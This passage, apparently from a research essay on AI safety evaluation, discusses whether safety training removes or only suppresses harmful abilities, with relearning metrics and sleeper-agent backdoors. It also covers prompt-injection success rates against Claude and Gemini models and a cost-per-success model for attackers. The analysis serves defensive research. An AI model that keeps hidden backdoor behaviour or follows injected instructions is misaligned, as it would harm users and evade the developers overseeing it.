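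Relearning offers a way to tell the accounts apart. Suppose a treated model needs $T_{\text{relearn}}$ steps of fine-tuning to regain a harmful ability, and a similar model that never had the ability needs $T_{\text{learn}}$ steps to acquire it. The share of the learning that survived the treatment is roughly

$$1 - \frac{T_{\text{relearn}}}{T_{\text{learn}}}$$

If the treated model needs 5 steps and the comparison model needs 500, the result is 0.99, which points to suppression. If both need 500, the result is 0, which is what we would expect from removal. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues are close to the comparison model this test requires.

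Slow recovery doesn't prove that training removed anything, however. Tamper-resistant training is designed to make fine-tuning inefficient, so it could raise $T_{\text{relearn}}$ without removing anything. A careful test would try many fine-tuning recipes and use the fastest recovery, so the measurement is itself a search for the worst case. Researchers who planted a backdoor can check directly whether the exact trigger still works, and then whether a little fine-tuning on unrelated examples brings the behaviour back.

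The sleeper agents fit the suppression account, since the hostile answer remained almost fully available. Sheshadri and colleagues found that latent training also made unlearning harder to reverse. This is evidence that it changes the model more deeply than ordinary fine-tuning does, but a model that relearns something more slowly may still have retained much of it. Most methods probably fall somewhere between the two accounts, and where they fall may differ for knowledge and behavioral tendencies.

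### Zero successes or a higher price

Tests can't establish that a defence is durable if "durable" means that no attack ever succeeds. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were independent samples from the attacks the model will face, the true failure rate could be as high as 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million tests with no successful attack. An adaptive attacker also looks for whatever the tests missed, rather than sampling at random. In a broader test that allowed 15 attempts, attacks on the same model succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

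The alternative is to measure how much effort each successful attack takes. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) adopts this standard, aiming to make attacks harder, more expensive and more complex because no model is completely immune. There has been real progress by this measure, as Opus 4.5 took about 17 times as many attempts per success as Gemini 2.5 Pro in the public competition. But The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports much higher success rates against Opus 4.5 for very strong attacks, with 4.7% succeeding at the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100.

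Attempts also don't capture the whole cost, because an attacker can reuse a discovery. If finding an attack costs F, each delivery costs c, and a share p of N deliveries succeed, then the cost per success is

$$\frac{F}{Np} + \frac{c}{p}$$

Suppose the search costs $1,000, each delivery costs one cent and 5% of deliveries work. An attacker with ten targets pays about $2,000 per success, while one with a million targets pays 22 cents. Adversarial training raises the cost per success by making attacks harder to find, which increases the search cost F, and less reliable, which lowers the success rate p. The attacks that transferred between models in the competition reduce the cost per success because they increase the number of targets N.

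The effort an attack takes can also differ greatly between uses of one model. VentureBeat reports a success rate of 78.6% for 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, while the rate in a coding environment was 0%. An attacker will choose the easier way in if both lead to the same data.

Making attacks expensive is a sensible goal against thieves, who give up when an attack costs more than it earns. It is a poor goal for the failures that worry alignment researchers most, where a single success could do enormous harm and the attacker may have a government's budget. Kurakin and colleagues recommend that developers add other defences rather than rely only on hardening the model. For instance, a developer can limit what an agent can do after it reads untrusted text, so that a successful injection gains the attacker less.
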